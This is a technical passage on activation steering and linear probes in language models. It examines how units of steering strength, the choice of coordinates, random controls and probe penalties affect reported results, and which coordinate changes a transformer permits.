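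Li and colleagues (2023) measure steering strength in standard deviations in inference-time intervention, a method that steers models towards truthful answers. The unit is σ = √(u·Σu), the standard deviation of the activations' projection onto u. This unit scales with each layer's activations, but the projection uses u, a displacement, as a functional, so the unit depends on the coordinates. In the example, σ is 1.80 in the original coordinates and 2 after the rescaling, or 0.81 and 0.45 mean differences. A coordinate-independent alternative takes the standard deviation of a probe's score, √(w·Σw), and adds the multiple of v that raises the score by this amount. With the discriminant probe, one unit is then 0.45 mean differences in both coordinate systems.

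Rotation keeps the length of h and moves it within the plane of h and v. If θ is the angle between them and q is the unit vector in that plane perpendicular to u, then h = r(cos θ u + sin θ q), and turning it by δ gives

r(cos(θ − δ)u + sin(θ − δ)q).

When θ is at most 90 degrees, the rotation adds some of u and shrinks the part of h perpendicular to v, which plain addition leaves unchanged. The shrinking can outweigh the addition. Turning (3, 4) by 10 degrees towards Δμ gives (3.65, 3.42), which lowers the discriminant probe's log-odds by 2.0 because the probe relies mostly on the second feature, which falls. After the rescaling, a 10-degree turn towards the transformed Δμ raises the log-odds by 0.6. An angle also doesn't specify the distance moved, since the same turn moves a long activation further than a short one.

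### Why normalization can reverse a ranking

A mean difference transforms as a displacement, so adding it with a fixed coefficient is equivariant:

A(h + αv) = Ah + αAv.

If a researcher scales the transformed vector Av to unit length and steers with strength α, the displacement is αAv/||Av||, or αv/||Av|| in the original coordinates. Scaling v to unit length instead gives αv/||v||. The first displacement is ||v||/||Av|| times the second, and this ratio varies with the direction of v unless A is a rotation or reflection times a constant.

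Suppose a logit has gradient g = (1, 2), and a researcher compares the steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have length 1, and their effects are 1 and 2, so the second feature looks twice as powerful as the first. Changing coordinates by A = diag(1, 4) turns the gradient into A^{-T}g = (1, 0.5) and the steering vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 4), so their effects are still 1 and 2. But if the researcher rescales both vectors to length 1 in the new coordinates, the effects become 1 and 0.5, and the second feature looks half as powerful as the first.

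The effect of a steering vector v per unit of length under an inner product M is g·v/√(v·Mv). For any two steering vectors that are not parallel, some M gives them any positive lengths we choose. If both raise the output, either one can therefore have the larger effect at equal norm, depending on M.

Steering with raw mean differences avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of moving by the gap between two datasets, which a researcher can enlarge by writing more extreme prompts. Finding the direction to which the model is most sensitive still requires a metric or some other measure of size.

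As with the penalty strength λ, tuning α on a wide and fine enough grid compensates for multiplying the unit by a constant. Xenos and colleagues tune α this way for each method. But if the unit varies from token to token, no single α can compensate, so the choice of unit still affects the results.

The scaling convention can also affect the choice of layer. Venhoff and colleagues choose layers by multiplying each candidate vector by the gradient of a measure of change in the model's predictions. This score is proportional to the vector's length, so rescaling the vectors differently at each layer can change which layer scores highest.

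### Norms across layers, models and tokens

Activation norms usually grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Adding an output o to h gives

||h + o||² = ||h||² + 2h·o + ||o||².

If each layer's output is roughly perpendicular to the sum it is added to, the squared lengths roughly add, so the activation grows longer with depth. A displacement of fixed length is then a smaller fraction of the activation's length at later layers.

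In Zhou's model, the mean activation norms at layers 22 to 24 ranged from about 244 to 391, and the lengths of the mean differences from 33 to 59. A strength of 1 in units of the activation norm would therefore move activations roughly seven times as far as one mean difference. Zhou expected steps that long to produce degenerate text but did not test them, and measured strength in mean differences instead. Even one mean difference for fear was too strong. On the validation images, it cut balanced accuracy on four emotion labels from 61% to 34%, where guessing would give 25%. Zhou settled on half a mean difference, which a researcher using activation norms could reproduce by setting α to about 0.07. The factor of seven therefore matters only if someone carries a coefficient from one convention to the other or treats 1 as a natural default.

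A few very large coordinates can dominate the norm. Suppose 4,094 of an activation's 4,096 coordinates have size 1 and the other two have size 200. The norm is then 290, but without those two coordinates it would be 64. A strength of 0.1 in units of the norm adds a displacement of length 29. If the steering vector has no weight on the two large coordinates, it shifts the rest by 45% of their norm, compared with 10% for a token without large coordinates. The standard deviation of activations along such a steering vector doesn't depend on the two large coordinates, because the vector has no weight on them.

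Norms also vary between tokens and prompts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, find that the first token of a prompt has its own distribution of norms in Llama and Qwen models, so an average over tokens depends on whether it includes that token. At middle and later layers, the norm of the last prompt token varies fairly little between prompts in Llama and Qwen but much more in Gemma, probably because of where Gemma applies normalization.

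The activation norm is still a useful reference for steering strength. Raj divides the length of each displacement by the typical activation norm at its layer and calls the result η. Across interventions on four models, the rank correlation between η and the increase in loss on ordinary text was 0.82. But equal values of η don't guarantee equal effects. When Raj fixed η at 0.20 and measured how steering towards one behaviour changed the others, the average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths.

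### An apparent increase with model size

Differences in norm might make larger models seem easier to steer when they are not. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examine this possibility as part of an audit of 17 models from five families. For a concept such as Paris, they subtract the mean activation on neutral sentences from the mean activation on sentences about the concept. They then add the resulting vector to the model's activations on neutral prompts and measure how much this raises the probability of words related to Paris.

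The steering effect rose steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was steered with a raw mean difference at a fixed layer and coefficient, and the effect was measured by the probability of the first target token. But the mean difference was 12% to 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient added a vector more than twice as long, relative to the activation, in some models as in others.

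Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a fraction of the activation norm, chose the layer and strength using one set of concepts, and tested them on others. They also replaced the first-token probability with a contrast between target words and control words, such as those for Paris and Tokyo. Steering worked at every model size, and its estimated effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of parameters (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The interval includes zero, so the trend is not significant, but a moderate increase remains possible.

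The raw unit alone cannot explain the original trend, since the relative length of the mean difference did not rise steadily with model size. To separate the causes, Wu and colleagues kept the contrast measure and the 24 concepts fixed, and varied the unit and how they chose the setting (the layer and strength). None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. The slope was 0.22 with raw units and a fixed setting (interval −0.02 to 0.62), and 0.31 with normalized units and a setting chosen on other concepts (interval −2.87 to 4.05). Wu and colleagues conclude that the trend came from the combination of unit, measure and setting. The intervals are wide enough to be consistent with either this conclusion or a real trend, and the point estimates don't suggest that normalization reduced the slope.

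Measuring strength in units of the activation norm did not make a fixed setting reliable either. At two thirds of the model's depth and a strength of one activation norm, the share of concepts that passed all controls was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% from the smallest model to the largest. When the layer and strength were chosen using other concepts, the share was between 71% and 100%. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the layer, because every model did best at about 80% of its depth. The best strength also differed between models, and stronger steering eventually reduced the effect.

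### How the response changes with strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive response curves for raw mean differences in a simplified language model. The model learns a vector h for each context, computes its logits as Wh for a matrix W, and matches the training probabilities exactly. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in the contexts with the concept minus its average in the contexts without it. Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant that is the same for all tokens, so adding αv to h adds αM(z) to the logit of z, again up to such a constant. The steered probability is therefore

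p_α(z) = p(z)e^{αM(z)} / ∑_y p(y)e^{αM(y)},

where p(z) is the unsteered probability. The logarithm of p_α(z) changes at the rate M(z) − E_α[M], where E_α[M] is the average of M under the steered probabilities. This average grows with α. Most tokens therefore become more likely until the average reaches their own M(z), and less likely after that. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and M values of 2, 1 and 0. As α increases from zero, the second token's probability rises from 20% to a peak of 27% at α = 0.97, then falls towards zero as the first token's probability approaches 100%. Stronger steering can therefore make a word that belongs to the concept less likely.

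The formula contains only probabilities, so the curve as a function of α is the same in all coordinates. If a researcher scales v to unit length, the curve depends on the coordinates, because the peak is then at a strength of 0.97||v|| and ||v|| varies with the coordinates. If v has the same lengths as Δμ in the two-dimensional example, the peak is at 2.18 before the coordinates are rescaled and 4.35 after.

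The theory also predicts the cost of steering. In a context with unsteered probabilities p, the expected increase in the model's loss is

log E[e^{αM}] − αE[M] ≈ ½α² Var(M),

with the averages taken under p. The loss has no term proportional to α because the unsteered model is already optimal. For small strengths, doubling the displacement therefore quadruples the damage. A convention that makes one steering vector twice as long as another can then produce a large difference in side effects, which is a reason to compare vectors at equal side effects instead of equal length.

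Taimeskhanov and colleagues test these predictions on eleven language models with 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. They usually compute each steering vector from 500 texts that express the concept and 500 that do not. At each strength, they sample 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and use another model to judge whether the concept is present. The concept's frequency mostly follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. In the exceptions, the models sometimes produce repeated punctuation. The probabilities of most concept-related tokens rise and then fall, as predicted.

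The loss on a million tokens of web text had a U shape around zero strength but levelled off at large strengths, where the quadratic approximation fails. A transformer normalizes the residual stream before computing its logits, so as the strength α grows, the logits approach those of the normalized steering vector v alone. In this limit, neither the prompt nor the original length of v affects the prediction. The choice of unit only changes how large α must be to approach the limit.

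### Separating angle from norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the norm of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separate these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They steer at 75% of each model's depth and set a target cosine γ between the steered activation and v. If the cosine is c before steering, plain addition reaches the target when the added vector has length

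r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

Spherical steering reaches the same direction but keeps the norm at r, which shrinks the part of the activation perpendicular to v. The table shows the consequences for an activation that starts perpendicular to v (c = 0), with all lengths relative to the original activation.

| Target cosine γ | Length of the added vector | Norm after plain addition | Perpendicular part after spherical steering |
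|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

At high values of γ, spherical steering damaged the models much more than addition did. It raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) more and led to lower scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge). Aparin and Gaintseva then multiplied the spherically steered activations by a factor β, which changes their norm but not their direction. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the task scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Since 1.2 was the largest value they tried, the best β may be higher.

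Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation of fixed norm has limited capacity, so a strong concept leaves less room for other information. Judging from the table, the damage may have a simpler explanation. Spherical steering at γ = 0.7 shrinks the part of the activation perpendicular to v to 71% of its original size, and β = 1.2 restores it to 86%. Later layers then add their outputs to this weakened signal.

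Aparin and Gaintseva also added the same vector to every token, with and without restoring each activation's original norm afterwards, and found very similar results. This complicates both accounts and means that norm alone cannot explain the damage. They point to differences in how the methods distribute the change in angle across tokens. All these experiments used one random seed and two splits of the data.

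They also trained probes on the activations, on the activations scaled to unit length, and on the norms alone. Scaling hardly affected accuracy, and the norms alone gave accuracy close to chance. They conclude that models represent these concepts mainly in the direction of the activation. The near-chance accuracy shows that the norm carries little information about the concepts. But scaling removes only one of several thousand degrees of freedom, so a probe would usually lose little accuracy from it whether or not the conclusion is right.

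A strength expressed as γ and β describes a Euclidean intervention more precisely than α does, but it still depends on the coordinates. For example, the rescaling changes the cosine between (3, 4) and Δμ from 0.89 to 0.96.

### Random directions as controls

To check that a result depends on the direction of v, researchers often repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same Euclidean length. In Zhou's main experiment, the fear vector raised the share of unsafe buildings the model recognized as unsafe from 27.0% to 75.7%, while a random vector of equal length had no significant effect (p = 0.46).

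Outperforming a random vector of the same length is a fairly easy test to pass in high dimensions. For an output with gradient g, the first-order effect of a random vector of length r has mean zero and standard deviation r||g||/√d. With d = 4096, that standard deviation is 1/64 of the largest first-order effect possible at this length. Many vectors computed from real activations would have a larger effect than a random vector, even if they were unrelated to the concept.

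Equal length also doesn't make two perturbations equally typical of the model's activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa use a measure that takes typical variation into account. If activations have a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the best detector for a known steering vector v has a signal-to-noise ratio of

α√(v·Σ^{-1}v).

This is the length of αv under the inner product M = Σ^{-1}, and it is the same in every coordinate system. A step along a direction in which activations barely vary counts as large even if its Euclidean length is small.

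Suppose activations have a variance of 100 in 96 "wide" directions and 0.01 in the other 4,000 "narrow" ones. A natural fluctuation has a Euclidean length of about 98, nearly all of it in the wide directions, and a length of about 64 under Σ^{-1}. A vector of Euclidean length 98 in a uniformly random direction has only 2% of its squared length in the wide directions. Its length under Σ^{-1} is about 970, 15 times that of the natural fluctuation. Whether it also has a larger effect depends on how sensitive the model is to the narrow directions. If the model is mostly insensitive to them, the random vector will be a weak control.

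Lee and Heimersheim (2024) show in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. Earlier work had found that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, the parts of activations that these networks fail to reproduce, changed a model's predictions more than random perturbations of the same Euclidean size did. This made the errors look pathological. When Lee and Heimersheim used random perturbations that reflect the covariance of real activations as the baseline, the effect of the errors was no longer unusually large.

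Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a concept vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of concepts that it had not seen in training. They also tested Gemma 2 9B on random vectors with the same length as the concept vectors, and it correctly rejected 94% of them. An eighth of the training examples contained such noise, and the model had probably learned to reject it, so this result doesn't show that random perturbations are hard to notice. How well the model detected vectors from other extraction methods depended on how closely they aligned with the mean differences used in training.

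Raj uses stricter controls, comparing steering vectors with three kinds of control vector at 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. The first kind is random vectors of equal length. The second is computed from the same pairs of examples as the steering vector, after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within pairs. These shuffled vectors follow the covariance of the differences within pairs, so they favour directions in which real examples differ. The third is random vectors scaled until they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, to within 10%, which sets their strength without using Euclidean length. The steering vectors changed the average probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points, while the average effect of each kind of control was close to zero.

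## Measured effects on detection and steering

The unit of strength can change which steering vector looks stronger, so a fair comparison of directions has to hold something other than length fixed. Sadeghi and Becker hold side effects fixed. They measure detection and steering along the ridge family w_λ = (Σ + λI)^{-1}Δμ, which approaches the direction of the mean difference as λ grows. Earlier studies usually compared only a trained probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker cite Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark for the finding that the mean difference can steer better.

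### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker study LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, mainly at one layer in each, about 44% of the way through the network. They estimate Δμ and Σ from 2,944 true and false answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment. They compare 14 members of the family, including the mean difference.

The detection results are AUROCs on held-out texts. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a given probe has the same AUROC in all coordinate systems.

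To steer, they scale w_λ to unit length and add a||h||w_λ to the activation h, where a is the strength. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the margin by which the true answer's log-likelihood exceeds that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the prompt is the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

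They test each direction at six strengths and also record how much it changes the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, measured by KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. They then compare all directions at the same divergence, which is between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept. This is the divergence that the mean difference causes at a = 0.1, or at a = 0.01 in Gemma, where activations have much larger norms. For small displacements the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolate between the measured strengths using the square root of the divergence.

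This procedure removes the length of the steering vector from the comparison. Doubling the vector halves the strength needed to reach the budget and leaves the effect at that budget unchanged. The length of h still determines how large the push is at one token relative to another, but in the same way for all 14 directions.

### Where detection and steering peak

Detection was best near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. The best AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept, while the mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with a direction much closer to the mean difference.

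The table expresses each effect as a percentage of the mean difference's effect at the same size of side effect. A range of λ covers every value within one standard error of the best. Sadeghi and Becker picked the best steering direction on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

| | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | With matched texts | Effect of best steering direction | With matched texts |
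|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

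A probe that detected truthfulness well had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect when used for steering. For sentiment, the probe steered nearly as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect.

The sentiment gain depended largely on which texts were used to estimate the directions. In the main experiment, the probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts, the gain vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also became much weaker, so detection and steering still worked best in different parts of the family.

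Gemma's truthfulness result changed the opposite way. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ had a 30% larger effect than the mean difference, mostly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats.

Sadeghi and Becker propose an explanation for the shape of the steering curves, which assumes that only the component of a displacement along Δμ changes the model's behaviour. A direction's effect relative to the mean difference is then its cosine with Δμ, multiplied by the relative length of the displacement the budget allows. At the probe end of the family, the cosine is 0.25 to 0.46 and the allowed displacement is only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as for the mean difference. The predicted effect at λ = τ is therefore 33% to 63% of the mean difference's effect, compared with 21% to 100% measured.

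The explanation predicts where steering peaks in all six cases, but its predictions for Gemma are too low throughout. It also relies on the Euclidean metric, because it in effect assumes that the gradient of the output, a functional, is parallel to Δμ, a displacement. This assumption can fail, as it does for Gemma, where the mean difference has a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers the model. As a probe for truthfulness, Gemma's mean difference has an AUROC of only 0.596. The component lowers every direction's Euclidean cosine with Δμ but has little effect on the output.

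### What the Euclidean penalty contributes

The detection peak is evidence that a penalty can improve a probe as well as impose a convention. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in many directions, and a probe with almost no penalty relies entirely on those directions. If their true variance is close to the average, τ, adding λ = τ to the estimate gives them roughly the right weight.

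Held-out AUROC doesn't depend on coordinates, so this improvement holds under any choice of metric. Using the Euclidean metric amounted to a useful guess about variances that the labelled examples could not determine. Other guesses might work better, and Sadeghi and Becker note that a different covariance estimate would change where the members of the family lie.

The steering results depend on the Euclidean metric both in the penalty and in adding w_λ to the activation. If Σ were known and a researcher whitened the activations before applying the penalty and adding the vector, every vector in the family would be a multiple of Δμ in the original coordinates, and the gap between the best probe and the best steering vector would disappear.

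Sadeghi and Becker state this condition in their question, which concerns "the ordinary geometry of the hidden state". In that geometry, adding the weights of a good probe usually steers less than adding the mean difference when both degrade performance on neutral text equally. Haufe and colleagues showed that multiplying the discriminant by the covariance gives the mean difference, so a researcher with a well-estimated covariance can compute either from the other. The gap in steering therefore does not show that detection and steering use different information.

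### Other layers, budgets and methods of steering

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, using six members of the family. By their criterion, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference than detection did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference does not steer at all. In four of the 59, the two ranges of λ overlapped.

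Detection changed little with depth, but steering became much weaker. In LLaMA, steering along the mean difference moved the truthfulness margin by 0.46 nats at layer 10 and by 0.01 at layer 28, where the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.937. These effects are not exactly comparable because each layer has its own budget. The budget probably did not limit steering at layer 28, though, since LLaMA's budgets were larger at late layers than at early ones.

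The best intermediate direction is less consistent. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by at least 10% at every layer where the mean difference steered. For truthfulness, one did so only at some layers, including layers 16 and 18 of LLaMA. Some of the largest ratios between the two effects come from late layers, and they are large more because the mean difference had very little effect than because the intermediate direction had a strong one.

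The size of the budget mattered less. With budgets from a quarter to four times the original divergence, the best steering direction was still at λ = 3τ or beyond in all six main combinations. For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the direction at λ = τ still had 13% to 27% of the mean difference's effect. These figures come from saved curves and have no confidence intervals.

They also tried rotating activations towards w_λ, with a gate that controls how far each activation turns. This reached the budget in four of the six combinations, and in all four steering again favoured larger penalties than detection did. An intermediate direction now clearly beat the mean difference for truthfulness in LLaMA (by 73%) and Qwen (by 40%). However, for intermediate directions in those models, the gate opened two to ten times as far on the task texts as on the neutral sentences, while for the mean difference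 it opened about equally on both. The intermediate directions could therefore intervene more on the task texts for the same side effect on neutral text.

This problem is most visible with the gate, but additive steering could have a milder form of it. A budget on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption on the task or in longer generated text. Sadeghi and Becker fit and test the truthfulness directions on different questions from the same dataset, so some of the directions' success may be specific to TruthfulQA. A larger margin does not necessarily change which answer the model gives. Sadeghi and Becker's closed-form results may not carry over to weakly penalized logistic probes.

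### Steering towards "unknown" and away from errors

For a third concept, Sadeghi and Becker label 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, by whether any of a model's six answers is correct. Steering towards "unknown" made the models abstain on an additional 18% to 44% of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but on only 2% to 5% of those where they had mostly repeated the same wrong answer. On the inconsistent errors, steering with the best probe's direction had 73% to 100% of the effect of steering with the mean difference, a much smaller gap than for truthfulness.

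Steering rarely produced a correct answer. On questions where at least one of the model's other sampled answers was right, steering along the mean difference corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors in the three models, and steering along a random direction with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each group had only 33 to 71 questions.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report a more complete failure in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They recorded activations on 500 trivia questions and reduced them to between 97 and 184 principal components. They then trained logistic probes to detect wrong answers, choosing among five penalty strengths by cross-validation. The best probe in each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. Steering at six strengths corrected no wrong answers in any model.

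The vector Roy and colleagues add is the difference between the class means in the reduced space, although they describe this as steering along the probe's direction. The penalty affects the probe's weights but not that difference. The failure therefore cannot result from an unsuitable penalty or from adding a functional as if it were a displacement. They intervened at a single layer and token position, which may not have been enough. A single vector for all wrong answers also contains no information about the right answer to a particular question, so it could only help if the model was already close to giving that answer.

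### Carrying directions to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also measured the effect of confusing functionals with displacements. Probes carried between models with the rule for functionals kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own AUROC above chance. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86% to 91% with that rule, but only −10% to 17% with the rule for displacements.

The reverse mistake was just as serious. Gemma's mean difference had 62% to 81% of the effect of the other two models' own mean differences when it was carried into them as a displacement, but between −13% and 7% when it was carried as a functional. Using the wrong rule mattered less between LLaMA and Qwen, probably because their mean differences are also reasonable probes.

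With the correct rules, mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their effect, which was a smaller share than probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, since AUROC changes slowly near its maximum. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC to the distance between the class means in units of the score's standard deviation, probes kept 65% to 79%, which was more than mean differences kept in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps between models explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on the concept texts, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

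### What tuning the penalty changes

Most researchers fit logistic probes by optimization instead of using a closed form. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test how much these probes gain from a tuned penalty. They standardize each feature, try 100 penalty strengths, and refit the probe with the strength that gives the highest validation accuracy. As a control, they use a fixed penalty equivalent to scikit-learn's default of C = 1. They also classify with the mean difference in the original coordinates, placing the threshold halfway between the class means.

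They compare these methods on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. Three of the datasets contain factual statements, and the others cover sentiment (STSA), sarcasm and hate speech (HateXplain). The table gives test accuracy at the layer with the highest validation accuracy, averaged over the models.

| Dataset | Fixed penalty | Tuned penalty | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
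| Cities | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| STSA | 92.9% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Sarcasm | 91.7% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
| CounterFact | 80.0% | 84.3% | 79.8% |
| HateXplain | 70.2% | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| Common | 67.1% | 73.4% | 69.9% |

Tuning the penalty raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but the gain ranged from zero on Cities to 6.3 points on Common. It was largest on the datasets where all the methods made many mistakes.

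With 1,000 training examples, the fixed penalty is equivalent to a ridge penalty of about 0.004, which is weak compared with the standardized features' average variance of 1. The training data were also linearly separable in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. The fixed-penalty probes may therefore have been close to the maximum-margin direction, which would explain why a stronger penalty helped on noisy labels.

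On the three hardest datasets, the mean difference was about as accurate as the weakly penalized probe or better, and the tuned probe beat both. This resembles the peak between the two ends of Sadeghi and Becker's family. But the two families differ because Gao and colleagues standardize the features first. Converted back to the original features, their strong-penalty limit is Δμ with each entry divided by that feature's variance, which generally differs from the mean difference in the table.

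Tuning also made the directions more reproducible. In three of the models, Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the labelled examples each time, and averaged the absolute cosine between the resulting weight vectors. The median over models and datasets was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. These cosines correspond to angles of about 26 and 36 degrees, even though any two samples shared about 80% of their examples. Probes trained on separate datasets would probably differ more.

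The cosines also depend on coordinates. Gao and colleagues convert the probe weights back to the original features before comparing them. This divides each weight by the feature's standard deviation, so low-variance features can dominate the cosine. For the mean difference, which was more stable on average, features with large mean differences dominate instead. For xRFM, a nonlinear method that was less stable than the tuned probe, they compute the cosine in standardized coordinates. The gap between xRFM and the tuned probe therefore reflects differences in both stability and metric.

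Their steering method uses two inner products. The penalty measures the weights in standardized coordinates, but to steer, they convert the weight vector to the original coordinates, scale it to unit length, and add it there. Adding the weights while the features are still standardized might bring the displacement closer to the mean difference, as it does in the two-dimensional example.

Steering moved the probe's probability past its target of 0.9999 or 0.0001 in every case. Gao and colleagues use the probe to calculate the steering strength needed to do this, so the result is not evidence for the direction. They also had a language model judge 300 steered texts, and report that their method controlled sentiment better than GCS, another method of estimating concept vectors, with similar text quality. The comparison did not include the fixed penalty or the mean difference, so the effect of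 tuning on steering remains unknown.

### Similar accuracy, different directions

Probes with almost the same accuracy can point in very different directions. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, AUROC depends on the separation of the scores,

d' = w·Δμ/√(w·Σw),

through the formula Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Since Δμ = Σw* for the discriminant w*, the separation equals its maximum value multiplied by

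w·Σw*/√((w·Σw)(w*·Σw*)).

This is the cosine between w and w* under the inner product Σ. Accuracy therefore constrains the angle measured by Σ, but only loosely near the best direction, because the cosine is flat there. If the best AUROC is 0.97, a probe 26 degrees from the discriminant in this metric still has an AUROC of 0.955.

The Euclidean angle can be much larger. Suppose the two-dimensional example had a third feature with the same mean in both classes and a within-class variance of 0.0001. The probes (0.5, 4, 0) and (0.5, 4, 10) would both classify 86.8% of examples correctly, because the third feature varies too little to affect the scores. But their weights would be 68 degrees apart, and adding the second probe's weights to an activation would move the third feature by 1,000 within-class standard deviations.

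An L2 penalty discourages such weights, so it can make a direction more stable while accuracy barely changes. The analysis in *RAPTOR* doesn't cover this case because Gao and colleagues assume that activations have the same variance in every direction. Under that assumption, the cosine between probes trained on independent samples is about ρ²/(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the length of the weights' component along the true direction divided by the length of their perpendicular component. Training affects accuracy only through ρ, so an accurate probe also has a reproducible direction. When the variances are very unequal, as in the three-feature example, an accurate probe need not have a reproducible direction.

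For truthfulness in LLaMA, increasing λ from τ to 10τ lowered the AUROC by only 0.0065, but the direction's effect on the truthfulness margin rose from 21% to 74% of the mean difference's effect. Either penalty would therefore be suitable for scoring similar texts. When the directions are added to the model's activations, however, the one trained with the larger penalty is more than three times as effective at the same side effect.

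## Which coordinate changes a transformer permits

Rescaling the features before fitting a probe changes the description of the activations but not the network, which suggests an objection to much of the argument so far. A trained network comes in particular coordinates. If no change to its weights could rescale the activations while preserving the function it computes, those coordinates would not be arbitrary, and relying on their Euclidean norm might be harmless.

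The coordinate changes a transformer permits depend on where in the network the researcher reads the activation. The table lists the permitted maps for each location. An invertible map A is permitted if some change to the weights turns every activation h there into Ah without changing the predictions.

| Reading point | Permitted maps | Do all versions of the network share the same angles? |
|---|---|---|
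| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections, times a constant | Yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | The same, plus changes along one fixed direction | Only after removing that direction |
| Input to a layer, after the gains | Also a separate scale for each coordinate | No |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible map, or with rotary embeddings a rotation and a scale in each coordinate pair | No |
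| Values and head outputs | Any invertible map | No |

### The residual stream

Before a layer reads the residual stream, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(h) = diag(γ) n(h), where n(h) = √d h/||h||.

The layer then multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Only the product W diag(γ) matters, so we can fold the gains into W and set them to 1. If Q is a rotation or reflection, ||Qh|| = ||h|| and therefore n(Qh) = Qn(h). Replacing W with WQ^T gives the layer the same input as before:

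WQ^T n(Qh) = WQ^T Q n(h) = W n(h).

For the stream to become Qh everywhere, Q must also multiply the embeddings and every layer's output. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that the rewritten network computes the same function. They use this invariance to rotate activations onto their principal components and delete the smallest components.

For a general map A, the corresponding change would be to replace W with WA^{-1}, but this gives

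WA^{-1} n(Ah) = (||h||/||Ah||) W n(h).

The factor ||h||/||Ah|| depends on the activation h. With A = diag(1, 4), the factor is 0.31 for h = (3, 4) and 0.40 for h = (4, 3), so no fixed weight matrix can correct it for both. The objection is therefore right that the residual stream does not permit the rescaling in the two-dimensional example.

But a transformer does permit a uniform rescaling. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, points out that multiplying its input by a constant leaves its output unchanged. So if we double the embeddings and every layer's output, the later computations stay the same, apart from the effect of a small constant that most implementations add to the denominator. The architecture therefore gives angles in the residual stream a fixed meaning, but not lengths. After the doubling, a steering vector of fixed length has less effect,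 and so does a penalty with fixed λ. Sadeghi and Becker found a large difference in variance between their LLaMA and Gemma models, which a programmer could remove by rescaling without changing what either model computes.

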